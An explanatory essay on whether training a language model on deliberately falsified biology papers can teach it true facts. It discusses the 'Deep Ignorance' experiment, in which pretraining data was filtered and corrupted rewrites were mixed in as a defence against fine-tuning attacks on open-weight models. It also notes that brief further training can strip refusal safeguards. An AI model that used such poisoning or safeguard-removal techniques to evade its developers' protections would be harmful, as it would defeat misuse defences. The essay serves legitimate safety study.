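# Whether training on incorrect facts can teach a language model correct facts

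## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that learns to continue text, and nearly everything it can state about the world comes from the documents its developers trained it on. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on biology papers that another model had rewritten to be wrong often scored higher on a biology test. One would instead expect false documents to produce false answers, or at best no improvement. The researchers had also expected the opposite of what they found, writing that in theory false biology "cannot teach an LLM [large language model] correct facts if done correctly."

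Whether the result contradicts the theory depends on what "teach" means and what a test score measures. Suppose a test asks how many chambers a frog's heart has and offers the options two, three, four and five. The right answer is three: two atria, which receive blood, and one ventricle, which pumps it out. According to OpenStax's *31.1 Overview of the Circulatory System*, a section of a free biology textbook, fish hearts have two chambers, and mammal and bird hearts have four. That makes two and four tempting wrong answers, while five fits none of the vertebrates the section describes. Suppose also that the false training text gives the number as four.

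### How a model learns from text

Models process text in tokens, pieces about the size of a word or part of one. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training penalizes the model by the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) treats this loss as a measure of surprise, the amount of information needed to tell the model which token came next.

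If a model training on the false sentence "A frog's heart has four chambers" gives "four" a probability of 0.10 after "has", the loss at that position is 2.30 (using natural logarithms). Training then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make "four" more probable. If repeated exposure raises the probability to 0.60, the loss falls to 0.51. Because the probabilities at each position must add up to one, the other tokens together lose whatever probability "four" gains, and the correct answer, "three", usually becomes less probable.

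This calculation uses no facts about frogs, so if the document had contained "three" in the same place, training would have raised the probability of "three" in the same way. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pretraining text has no "true/false" labels and gives the model only examples of fluent language to imitate. The accompanying paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), adds that any large corpus inevitably contains errors and half-truths. A model can therefore repeat a falsehood because training succeeded in making it imitate the text. *Truthful AI* (2021) suggested this was the likely reason GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, repeated common misconceptions.

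Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this directly by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution received between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability split between the two, where 50% means no preference. Krestnikov traces the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the largest model in this comparison, with 86 million weights, gave the correct solution 59.0%. Training partly filtered out random errors but not consistent ones. The evidence is not conclusive, because these are tiny models trained on mathematics and the correct solutions did receive more probability than those following one false rule of a different construction,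 but the result fits what the loss formula would lead one to expect.

A trained model may still represent the difference between true and false, even though its training procedure does not check whether text is true. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, found that they could tell from a model's internal activity, before it answered, whether its answer would be truthful. They propose that this is because training text comes from writers who differ in reliability, and working out which kind of writer produced a text helps the model predict the next word. If so, a model could learn to predict "four" in one kind of document and "three" in other settings.

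### Pretraining, annealing and fine-tuning

Developers apply next-token training in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights each on 500 billion tokens of web pages. Annealing, which many developers call midtraining, is a late stretch of the same process. *Deep Ignorance* used another 50 billion tokens for it, half of them fresh web text and the rest mainly academic writing and examples of questions and instructions with their answers.

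*ReMiT* (2026) describes annealing as a stage of training in which the data are chosen more selectively and the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the weights, drops to nearly zero. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss falls much faster while the learning rate is dropping than in the rest of training, so developers save the material they care most about for the end. False documents mixed in at this point, as in the biology experiment, are therefore likely to affect the model more than they would earlier in training.

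Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on a narrow topic. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the fine-tuning data are often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus. In its simplest form, fine-tuning uses the same arithmetic as pretraining, but it starts from weights that already hold a great deal of information. A small dataset can change which parts of that information appear in the model's answers.

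It is hard to infer from the training data alone how much a language model knows, or whether it has learned a particular fact. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked individual facts through successive stretches of pretraining and found that models forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times in a stretch and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer.

### Facts and skills, false facts and new ones

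A fact here is a particular piece of information about the world, and a skill is a pattern that carries over from one case to many. Kalai and colleagues contrast spelling, which follows patterns that a model can learn, with people's birthdays, which follow none, so learning some people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict anyone else's.

The number of chambers in a frog's heart falls somewhere between the two. A model that had never seen a sentence about frogs, but had learned the anatomy of toads and newts, could make a good guess that the answer is three. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) raises this as a measurement problem, because text that never states a fact may still contain enough information to answer a question about it or support an educated guess. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) avoids this problem by training on invented biographies, designed so that a model can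 predict certain details only if it has learned them.

False text can still teach a model skills. A document that wrongly says frogs have four-chambered hearts gives the model practice with the words "atrium" and "ventricle" and with the way anatomists write. If the document is a multiple-choice question with lettered options, it also gives practice in answering with a letter.

False facts also differ from new facts. A false fact is a statement in the training data that is untrue, regardless of what the model has learned. A new fact is one that the model could not have supplied before. "A frog's heart has four chambers" is false, but its effect in training depends on what the model has already learned. A model that has learned from a zoology textbook already has "three" in its weights, and the sentence competes with that. A filtered model, one trained from scratch on data from which developers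 removed the documents on a topic (here amphibians), may have nothing that competes with the sentence. For such a model, "three" would have been just as new. The loss depends on the probability the model assigned to the text, not on whether the text is true, so an unexpected truth and an equally unexpected falsehood draw equally large penalties.

### What a test score measures

In a multiple-choice test the model gets the question and all the options together and picks one. In a cloze test it never gets the options side by side. O'Brien and colleagues ran the model once for each candidate answer and computed how probable it found that answer after the question, averaged over the answer's length:

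score(*a*) = (1/*n*) × [log *p*(*a*₁ | question) + … + log *p*(*a*ₙ | question, *a*₁ … *a*ₙ₋₁)]

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the tokens of the answer, and the candidate with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Without averaging, long answers would be at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by another number below one. In the frog example, each option is a single short word, so the test is effectively whether "three" is more probable than "two", "four" or "five".

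Cloze tests don't let a model compare options, and O'Brien and colleagues consider them harder than multiple-choice tests. Their model trained on unfiltered data scored 43.2% on a multiple-choice version of the biology test and 36.3% on a cloze version, but the two versions used different subsets of the questions, which may explain part of the gap. Cloze can be the more informative format for models still in pretraining. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) cites earlier work that found a much stronger signal in the cloze version of a task than in the multiple-choice version. Presumably a model has to learn how lettered options work before a multiple-choice test can reveal much else.

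On questions with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, which is called the chance level. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A model that knows a fifth of the answers should get 40%. Suppose it learns to rule out one wrong option on every question it cannot answer. It then guesses correctly a third of the time, so its expected score rises to 46.7%, although it knows no more answers than before.

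Luck also affects scores. On a test of 868 questions, the size of the multiple-choice version above, a pure guesser would score between about 22% and 28% in 95% of cases, so a score a point or two above chance means little by itself.

An increase in accuracy after false training is surprising because a model that had fully learned the false answer "four" would pick it whenever it was an option, and so would score below chance on those questions. If the false text had said "nine" and that was not an option, the model would have no particular reason to prefer any of the options.

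### Four ways a score can rise

A model might answer the frog question with "two" before a round of training and with the correct "three" afterwards. This would be odd if the training text gave the answer as "four". A similar gain would be less odd on a test with hundreds of questions, many of them only indirectly related to the false documents. In either case, at least four different changes could explain the extra correct answer.

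The model may not have known the answer before training and then learned it. This is teaching in the strict sense, because no prompt or other method could have recovered "three" from the weights before training, but one can afterwards. The information must come from somewhere. For example, a text might give the total number of heart chambers as four but still mention two atria and a single ventricle, which is enough to work out the correct total.

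Alternatively, the model may have learned "three" in pretraining but failed to produce it when asked. Training on text about amphibian anatomy, even with the wrong number, would then have made the stored knowledge easier to use, which is called elicitation. Donoway and colleagues point out that accuracy does not reliably distinguish elicitation from teaching, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can perform the same before training and improve by the same amount afterward. Elicitation may also need very little data. In their example, "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and one training example can show the model which is wanted without teaching it any arithmetic.

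Familiarity with a test's format or domain can raise a model's score even if the model neither knew the answer before training nor learned it during training. A model may have been losing marks because it continued the question with more prose instead of choosing an option, and practice with the format fixes that. Donoway and colleagues treat format as something models learn quickly and early, and warn against mistaking the early gain for a new ability. Familiarity with the domain helps a model rule out options. After training on enough text about vertebrate hearts, a model assigns a low probability to "five chambers" and guesses among the other three options.

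Finally, the model may have found a shortcut, a pattern in the test that yields right answers without any knowledge of biology. "Three" is the longest of the four options, so a model that always picked the longest option would get the frog question right. *Deep Ignorance* reports that this rule scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, its four-option benchmark. That is higher than the paper's unfiltered model scored on the version of the test that leaves out the most guessable questions.

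The theoretical claim is only that false documents cannot teach a model correct facts. Such documents could still raise its score by eliciting knowledge it already has, familiarizing it with the test or its subject, or steering it towards a shortcut. A higher score is therefore evidence against the claim only to the extent that these other explanations fail, and only if no true information had leaked into the documents.

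## The argument that false data cannot teach true facts, and its conditions

O'Brien and colleagues remark that false biology cannot teach a model correct facts, but they do not prove it. A standard theorem of information theory proves this only under conditions that false documents easily violate. Even when those conditions hold, the theorem does not rule out a rise in test scores.

### The argument step by step

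Let *A* be the correct answer to a test question, *M* everything that the model's weights hold before the false training, and *D* the false documents. The argument runs:

1. The model's answer after training depends only on *M*, on *D* and on chance, such as the random order of the documents.
2. *D* carries no information about *A* beyond what *M* already holds.
3. Therefore the model's expected accuracy after training cannot exceed the accuracy of the best guess that anyone could make from *M* alone.

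It is hard to dispute that the answer depends only on *M*, *D* and chance, because training uses nothing else. The exception is when a researcher trains several models and keeps the one with the best test score, because that score is computed using the correct answers.

The claim about information is the doubtful one. It means that if someone already knew what *M* held, reading *D* would not change the probability they gave to any answer. In symbols, *P*(*a* | *m*, *d*) = *P*(*a* | *m*) for every possible answer *a*, where *m* and *d* are the actual contents of *M* and *D*.

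Here, the probability that a frog's heart has three chambers describes how strongly the information stored in the model's weights supports that answer, since the fact itself never varies. If the weights hold clues of similar quality about thousands of questions, and the answer the clues favour is right half the time, then each favoured answer has a probability of 0.5.

Anyone guessing from *M* does best by always choosing the most probable answer. Averaged over everything that *M* might contain, the accuracy of this strategy is

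*V*(*A* | *M*) = Σₘ *P*(*m*) × maxₐ *P*(*a* | *m*)

*Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) uses the same formula for an attacker who has one try at guessing a secret. A model answering a test question is in a similar position, with the correct answer as the secret.

To prove the conclusion, fix *m* and *d*. After training, the model gives each answer *a* with some probability *q*(*a*), and these probabilities add up to one. Which answer it gives is now random and independent of the truth, so the probability of a correct answer is the sum of *q*(*a*) × *P*(*a* | *m*, *d*) over all answers. Because *D* adds no information, this equals the sum of *q*(*a*) × *P*(*a* | *m*), which is a weighted average of the numbers *P*(*a* | *m*) and so is at most the largest of them, maxₐ *P*(*a* | *m*). This bound holds for every *m* and *d*, so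 averaging over them gives an expected accuracy of at most *V*(*A* | *M*).

In the frog example, suppose *M* supports "three" with probability 0.50, "two" with 0.30, "four" with 0.18 and "five" with 0.02. The best guess is "three", which is right with probability 0.50. If false training leads the model to answer "four" 60% of the time and "three" the other 40%, its chance of being right is 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.50, or about 0.31. No mixture of answers has more than a 0.50 chance of being right.

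This is an instance of the data-processing inequality. In the version that Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) give in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, processing a system's output cannot increase the information an adversary has about the system's input. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives a version for decisions, in which adding noise to data cannot lower the smallest expected loss a decision maker can achieve with them. Here, training is the processing, and uninformative documents can only act as noise.

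The inequality holds on average, but it can fail in a single case. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a program reports the true answer to a yes-or-no question two times in three, and a second program then changes half of the yeses to noes. An observer who sees the first program's output guesses right 67% of the time, while one who sees only the final output guesses right about 58% of the time. But if the truth is "no", the first program reports "yes", and the second changes it to "no", then only the observer of the final output guesses right. In the same way, false training could by luck push a model from "two" to "three" on the frog question. Over hundreds of questions, such luck mostly cancels out.

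### The limit applies to the best possible score

*V*(*A* | *M*) is the accuracy of an ideal reader of the weights, and a real model may score well below it. If the ideal reader would score 60% and the model currently scores 40%, training on documents with no information about the answers could still raise the model's score to 60%.

Such a gain would be elicitation, as when text about amphibian anatomy makes a stored fact about frogs easier to use.

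Arithmetic is a more extreme example. An ideal reader needs no training data to multiply 347 by 829, because the answer follows from the question alone. A model that cannot multiply will still score close to zero on such problems.

Several researchers have tried to define information in a way that allows for this. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that depends on the modelling power and computing limits of whoever uses the data. By that measure, computation can create information, which violates the data-processing inequality. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes the same point with BERT, an early language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers. Those numbers provably hold the same information about any task as the original sentences, yet they are much more useful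 to other programs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that standard information theory assumes observers with unlimited computing power, and that for a limited learner even the order of the data matters.

None of this refutes the theorem, which covers all the available information, while these measures cover only the part a limited learner can use. But it makes the theorem hard to test. Nobody can calculate *V*(*A* | *M*) for a model with billions of weights. If a prompt or fine-tuning method reliably draws out correct answers, the limit is at least as high as the accuracy it reaches, but a failure to draw them out doesn't show that the limit is low. A rise in accuracy could contradict the theorem only on questions where the limit is known in advance, such as the birthday of an invented person who appears nowhere in the earlier data. The best possible guess is then right about one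 time in 365.

### A guaranteed falsehood carries information

False documents also tend to violate the condition that *D* carries no information about *A*. Suppose someone who knows nothing about frogs is asked a question about them with four equally likely answers, and a reliable informant picks a wrong answer at random and says that it is wrong. Three answers remain, so the chance of guessing correctly rises from 25% to 33%.

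Information theorists measure such gains in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Going from four possibilities to three yields log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Possible answers | Different wrong answers ruled out | Information gained | Best guess before | Best guess after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.415 bits | 25% | 33.3% |
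| 4 | 2 | 1 bit | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 bits | 25% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0014 bits | 0.1% | 0.1001% |

A wrong answer therefore helps the learner a lot when there are few possible answers and almost nothing when there are many. How much it helps also depends on the probabilities the learner already assigns to those answers. In the frog example, ruling out "five" raises the probability of the best guess only from 50% to 51%, because "five" was never likely, while ruling out "two" raises it to 71%.

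One can also put a limit on the gain when the options are not equally likely. For each statement *d* that the informant might make, take the highest probability of that statement under any of the possible truths, and add these up:

*C* = Σ_d maxₐ *P*(*d* | *a*)

If the informant's choice depends only on the truth and on chance, the statement can multiply the best achievable accuracy by at most *C*. When the informant picks at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, each of the four possible statements has a probability of at most 1/3, so *C* is 4/3. A learner whose best guess was right 60% of the time could then reach at most 80%. With 1,000 possible answers, *C* is 1000/999.

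The information comes from the informant's knowledge, since nobody can reliably avoid the correct answer without knowing it. Someone who picked an option at random would convey nothing about frogs, but would also be right a quarter of the time. So a statement that is certain to be false generally carries some information about the truth, unless *M*'s weights already rule it out. If they encode enough anatomy to exclude a nine-chambered heart, for example, a document in which a frog's heart has nine chambers does not change the odds of the other answers.

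Anyone writing false training documents therefore faces a trade-off. Absurd claims reveal nothing about the truth, but a model that already knows related facts may have little reason to believe them. A model is more likely to believe a plausible claim, but anyone who knows the claim is false can use it to rule out one of the likely answers.

### Ordinary training imitates the wrong answer

A learner can benefit from a wrong answer only by treating it as wrong. Next-token training instead makes the false answer more probable, whether or not the document's writers knew it was false.

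Other training procedures use wrong answers correctly. In complementary-label learning, each training example is labeled with a class it does not belong to. For example, a photograph of a frog might be labeled "not a newt". According to *Complementary-label learning for arbitrary losses and models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2019), the field's founding paper (Ishida and others, 2017) introduced a way to estimate a classifier's ordinary error from such labels alone. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. The original method restricted the loss function in ways that excluded popular choices, and the 2019 paper set out to remove those restrictions.

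To see how this can work, suppose there are *K* classes and the wrong label is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 incorrect ones. Let loss(*k*) be the penalty that the learner would receive if *k* were the correct class. An estimate of its true loss is then

Σₖ loss(*k*) − (*K* − 1) × loss(named wrong class)

In the frog example, a learner might give "two", "three", "four" and "five" probabilities of 0.30, 0.50, 0.18 and 0.02. The losses are then 1.20, 0.69, 1.71 and 3.91, which total about 7.52. If the label is "not two", the estimate is 7.52 − 3 × 1.20, or 3.91 using the unrounded losses. For "not four" it is 2.38, and for "not five" it is −4.21. The average of the three estimates is 0.69, exactly the loss on the correct answer, "three", although "three" appears in none of the labels. A learner that reduces this estimate over many examples is therefore learning the true classes from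 false ones.

The individual estimates vary widely, and one is negative, although a real cross-entropy loss cannot be. *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) studies the problems that such negative values cause. It also notes that the wrong labels need not be uniformly random, provided the learner knows how likely each wrong label is for each true class. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (2019) covers examples with several wrong labels each, as in the second and third rows of the table above.

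Complementary-label learning shows that false data can sometimes teach true facts. But it needs a fixed list of classes, a loss function built for the purpose, and knowledge of how the false labels arose. Ordinary language-model training on false biology has none of these.

Imitating false data can still put information about the right answer into a model's weights in one case, when the errors vary but never include that answer. Suppose many documents about the same frog say at random that its heart has two, four or five chambers, but never three. A model that fitted them perfectly would give each wrong number a probability of one-third and "three" a probability of zero, so it would score zero on the frog question. Yet anyone who knew how the documents were produced could recover the truth by choosing the option to which the model gives the lowest probability. For the same reason, a score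 far below chance suggests that knowledge of the answers entered the process somewhere, since a test-taker who knew nothing could not avoid the right option so consistently.

Even if a language model recognises that a set of documents is false, the training loss gives it no direct reason to infer the right number of chambers. Recognising unreliable text helps it to predict more unreliable text. Such recognition is plausible, because Joshi and colleagues found that models represent something about how truthful an answer will be.

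### How true information gets into false documents

A much simpler way for a model to learn true facts from false documents is leakage, since documents that are false as a whole usually contain many true statements. If someone falsifies five of the 20 claims in an article on frogs, the other 15 are still true, and a model can learn them by imitation without recognising that anything is false.

The effect on a test could be large. Suppose a four-option test has one question on each of the 20 claims, and the false version of each changed claim is among the options. A model that knows none of the answers scores 25% by guessing. If it learns the article perfectly, it gets the 15 true claims right and the five false ones wrong, for a score of 75%. Learning the article would stop improving the score only if at least 15 of the 20 claims were false. If the false versions are not among the options,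 the model might guess at random on those questions, and even an article with 19 false claims would leave its score slightly above 25%.

True claims can also reveal which ones are false, as in the earlier example of a text that miscounts the heart's chambers but mentions two atria and one ventricle. Anyone falsifying the data has to find and change every statement that implies the correct answer. In a scientific article, those statements may be spread over several paragraphs, and some may be in other documents.

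The false claims also carry information about the true ones, because a replacement usually resembles what it replaced. Suppose a document names pepsin, instead of amylase, as the substance in saliva that breaks down starch. Both are digestive enzymes, although pepsin works on proteins in the stomach. If a test offers amylase, insulin, haemoglobin and keratin, a model that has learned only that the answer is a digestive enzyme will choose correctly.

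The same applies to numbers. If the answer could be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, a random wrong number provides about 0.0014 bits of information. If the falsifier always moves the true number up or down by one, a reader who knows this gains about 9 bits, because at most two candidates remain. The chance of guessing correctly rises from 0.1% to about 50%. Even a model with no information about how the falsifier picks numbers can benefit. After training on the false value 52, it may give the true value, 51, a higher probability than 12, 300 or 900 because 51 is closer. One of the two rewritten versions that O'Brien and colleagues used had to look plausible to non-experts, so it is likely to contain near misses of this kind.

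Strict rules for changing facts can reveal even more about the truth. If the falsifier adds one to every number, the false text holds exactly as much information as the true text, because subtracting one recovers the original. The same is true if the falsifier swaps names consistently. A reader who already knew a few of the facts could work out the substitutions and reverse them in the rest of the text. Ordinary training doesn't require a model to do this, but the documents contain the information, so the theorem no longer rules out learning the true facts from them.

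### When random errors cancel out

A model can also learn the correct fact when documents contradict each other. If each document gets its own random error, the remaining true statements may be more common than any single false version.

The classic demonstration comes from research on image classifiers. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) took correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 copies of each image. About ten of those 100 random labels are correct by chance, so the correct digit gets about 11 of the 101 labels and each wrong digit gets about ten. A neural network trained on this mixture still reached more than 90% accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

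Results were similar for photographs, though at lower levels of noise. Networks trained with ten random labels for each correct one scored over 85% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. On ImageNet, a larger and harder set, a network trained with five random labels for each correct one had the right category among its top five guesses more than 70% of the time. Accuracy also depended on the type of network. A perceptron, the simplest design in the MNIST comparison, scored only 40% at the highest noise level.

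Rolnick and colleagues explain that the random labels pull the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, leaving a small but consistent signal from the correct labels. This works only with enough correct labels. On MNIST, their network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

They also tested noise that favoured particular wrong digits, using 20 noisy labels for every correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. So the network could still learn the correct digits when most labels were false, as long as the false labels were not too concentrated on one wrong digit.

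This result may not apply to a falsifier who deliberately avoids the truth. The random labels in these experiments included the correct digit, and Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assumed that the noise did not come from an adversary. If all 100 added labels were wrong, each incorrect digit would get about 11 labels and the correct digit only one, making the correct answer the least common. With ten classes, the correct label is the most common only if there are fewer than nine wrong labels for each correct one.

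In free text, the right answer can still be the most common one with a higher share of errors, because there are many more ways to be wrong. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, and a collection of documents gives the right one 20 times and random wrong ones 5,000 times. Each wrong answer appears about five times on average, so the right answer is very likely to be the most common, even though 99.6% of the statements are false.

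Facts also differ from digits in how many examples a model can learn from. A network can learn what a seven looks like from thousands of different sevens, so one mislabeled image matters little if the others are labeled correctly. But if only three documents mention the number of chambers in a frog's heart and all three are wrong, a language model cannot learn the correct number unless it can infer it from related facts about other amphibians.

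### Language models trained on contradictory text

Few controlled experiments train language models on true and false text side by side. Krestnikov's preprint on mathematical problems addresses the question most directly. In his main comparison, training partly filtered out random errors but not consistent ones.

The measure behind this finding is deliberately strict. Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that his error generator could produce and calculated

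share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + Σᵢ *P*(falseᵢ)]

A model that merely reproduced the even split between correct and wrong solutions in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. Researchers more often compare the probability of the correct solution with that of a single wrong one, and Krestnikov shows that this can mislead. If the other 50% is split evenly among *N* different errors, the correct solution has a probability of 0.5 and each error only 0.5/*N*. The correct solution is then more probable than each error, even though the model has no preference for truth.

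Krestnikov saw this when he increased the number of false rules from one to two. The proportion of pairs in which the model favoured the correct solution rose from 47% to 79%, while the correct share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In an earlier version, he presented the rise as evidence about how models filter errors, but he later withdrew that claim.

False documents that contradict one another could raise a model's test score even if the model has no tendency to prefer truth. A multiple-choice test gives credit for the option the model ranks highest, however much probability that option gets. If half of the documents on frogs say the heart has three chambers and the rest are split evenly among two, four and five, a model that reproduced these frequencies would give "three" 50% and each alternative about 17%, and would answer correctly every time. If all the false documents said "four",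 then "three" and "four" would each get 50%, and the model would have no basis for choosing between them.

The answers that Krestnikov's models generated when solving problems fit this account. The largest model trained with random errors got 52.8% right, compared with 35.5% for the largest trained with a consistent false rule. The smallest models scored 31.1% and 20.8%, respectively. He notes that splitting may also contribute to this gap.

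The two kinds of error also had different effects when they were in the majority. With two random errors for every correct solution, the model gave correct solutions 45% of the probability, compared with 33% if it had followed the frequencies. With four random errors, it gave them 36%, compared with 20%. Consistent errors gained a clear advantage from greater numbers. When they made up 60% of the solutions, the model favoured the false version in 72% of pairs, and when they made up 80%, it did so in 90%.

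Whether the model can predict which error will appear also seems to matter. In a further experiment, a digit in the problem determined which of several false answers the training text used. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights gave the correct solution 43% to 45% of the probability, compared with roughly 55% to 57% when the error was random. Krestnikov cautions that this could reflect lower confidence in the correct answer rather than a shift towards the false one. A model with 474 million weights still gave the correct solution 65% of the probability when the only alternative was the false answer selected by the digit.

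In these experiments, consistent errors compete with the truth better than random ones, but they don't prevail over it when true and false examples are equally common. Krestnikov found the same lack of filtering with Wikipedia paragraphs in which he systematically swapped names, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". His models favoured the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of comparisons.

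The one exception among the consistent rules was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. In that case, the 86-million-weight model gave 55.6% of the probability to the correct version. Krestnikov offers no explanation backed by measurement. This is only weak evidence that true surroundings might undermine a false claim in a partly falsified document, because it is a single result on arithmetic.

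Testing on mathematics may also exaggerate the advantage of truth over random error. Correct solutions all follow the same rules, so each one helps a model predict the next, but no such rule gives the number of chambers in a frog's heart. Krestnikov also trained his models from scratch, whereas a model given false biology late in training already has a large *M*. That *M* could favour the truth or, if the earlier data left out the topic, do nothing to counter the false version.

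### What "if done correctly" has to mean

The theorem requires that the false documents would have been just as probable whichever of the remaining possible answers had been true. Formally, for each tested answer,

*P*(*d* | *a*, *m*) must be the same for every answer *a* that *m* leaves possible.

To meet this condition, the falsifier must change the central claim of each document and every other statement from which the answer follows, with all the documents taken together. It must also choose the replacements without letting the true answer influence their size, category or pattern. A replacement that has to differ from the true answer can meet the condition only approximately, unless *M* has already ruled out the true answer. With *K* possible answers and one wrong answer picked at random, the best achievable accuracy can then rise by a factor of up to *K*/(*K* − 1), which is negligible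 for large *K* but not for four options.

The theorem doesn't require the false documents to be consistent with one another, since documents can contradict each other without carrying any information about the truth. Consistency may well help a false claim displace a true one, though. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that they failed to implant coherent false beliefs because they rewrote each document separately.

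The claim that survives can then be put exactly. If the false documents meet the condition above, and nobody uses the correct answers to select the model, then

expected accuracy after training ≤ *V*(*A* | *M*).

The right-hand side is the best accuracy that the model's existing weights could support, not the model's score before training, which may be much lower.

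## An experiment with false biology documents

O'Brien and colleagues produced two sets of false documents from the same biology papers. They wanted to strengthen a safeguard against misuse, but neither set did so convincingly.

### Why the researchers filtered out biology text

The project was mainly about filtering. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing safeguards. In a blog post, they argue that a model that has lost all its safeguards is still unlikely to help with a subject it has not learned.

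They tested this on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons, because the WMDP-Bio benchmark already covered it. The benchmark comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects, including ones its makers used to write the questions.

The researchers built the filter by having Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, extract technical terms from these papers to create a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. Their weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in annealing it kept flagged documents that a small classifier labeled harmless.

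The blocklist also removed a lot of ordinary biology. A random sample of its terms includes "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells), "bioinformatics" and "firefly luciferase" (the enzyme that makes fireflies glow). On one of the researchers' labelled evaluation sets, it flagged 98% of the documents about the target knowledge, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else. The filtered training data would therefore have contained little of the vocabulary that WMDP-Bio uses, and false documents could reintroduce some of it.

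Filtering worked well as a safeguard. The researchers simulated an attacker by training the filtered models on the original papers for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Their scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's.

O'Brien and colleagues then reasoned that if keeping knowledge out of a model makes that knowledge harder to add later, teaching the model false information should make it harder still. An attacker would presumably have to overwrite the wrong answers as well as teach the right ones. Anthropic's alignment team had already reported changing a model's beliefs with false documents.

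### How they made the false documents

The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to rewrite the 24,453 papers in two ways. They call the results "weakly" and "strongly" corrupted, but "plausible" and "scrambled" are clearer names because the researchers also use "weak" and "strong" for their filters.

For the plausible version, Claude was prompted to make changes that a non-expert would not notice. It had to replace important numbers, advanced vocabulary and the names of things such as genes, proteins and cell types, and occasionally make up a word. It had to leave common-knowledge biology unchanged and alter only material at college level or above.

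For the scrambled version, Claude had to keep the main subject of each paragraph but thoroughly corrupt the information about it, replacing that information with high-school material on organelles, the working parts of a cell. The prompt said the result should be "somewhat nonsensical".

To illustrate the difference, suppose a paper states, "Frogs take in oxygen through their skin as well as their lungs. The vagus nerve slows the frog's heart by releasing acetylcholine." A plausible rewrite might keep the first sentence and change the second to "The phrenic nerve slows the frog's heart by releasing melatonin." A scrambled rewrite might read, "The frog's ribosome slows its mitochondria by releasing chlorophyll into the cell membrane."

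The plausible rewrite gets the nerve and the chemical wrong, but it still correctly conveys that a nerve can slow the heart by releasing a chemical. The scrambled rewrite conveys almost nothing true about frogs, although it uses the names of real cell parts.

The researchers added each version to the annealing data of a strongly filtered model and compared the two resulting models with the one that had only been filtered. Their description of the experiment omits the proportion of false documents in the mixture. The attack's 305 million tokens covered the original papers twice, so one pass is about 150 million tokens. If each set of rewrites was about as long as the originals and the model read it once, it made up roughly 0.3% of the 50 billion annealing tokens.

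The published descriptions also differ on when this training took place. The paper describes mixing the documents into annealing, but O'Brien and colleagues list the same step as "post-training" by fine-tuning in their online collection of models. A small share of false text spread through 50 billion tokens could have a very different effect from the same text used on its own at the end.

### What the models scored without false documents

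The multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio has 868 questions and leaves out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The cloze version has 1,076 questions. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

EleutherAI, the research organisation that worked on the models with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published these scores in its model card, the documentation that accompanies a released model:

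| Model | Multiple-choice | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, before annealing | 38.25% | 36.06% |
| Unfiltered, after annealing | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Strong filter, before annealing | 33.29% | 25.65% |
| Strong filter, after annealing | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Weak filter, after annealing | 33.99% | 26.77% |

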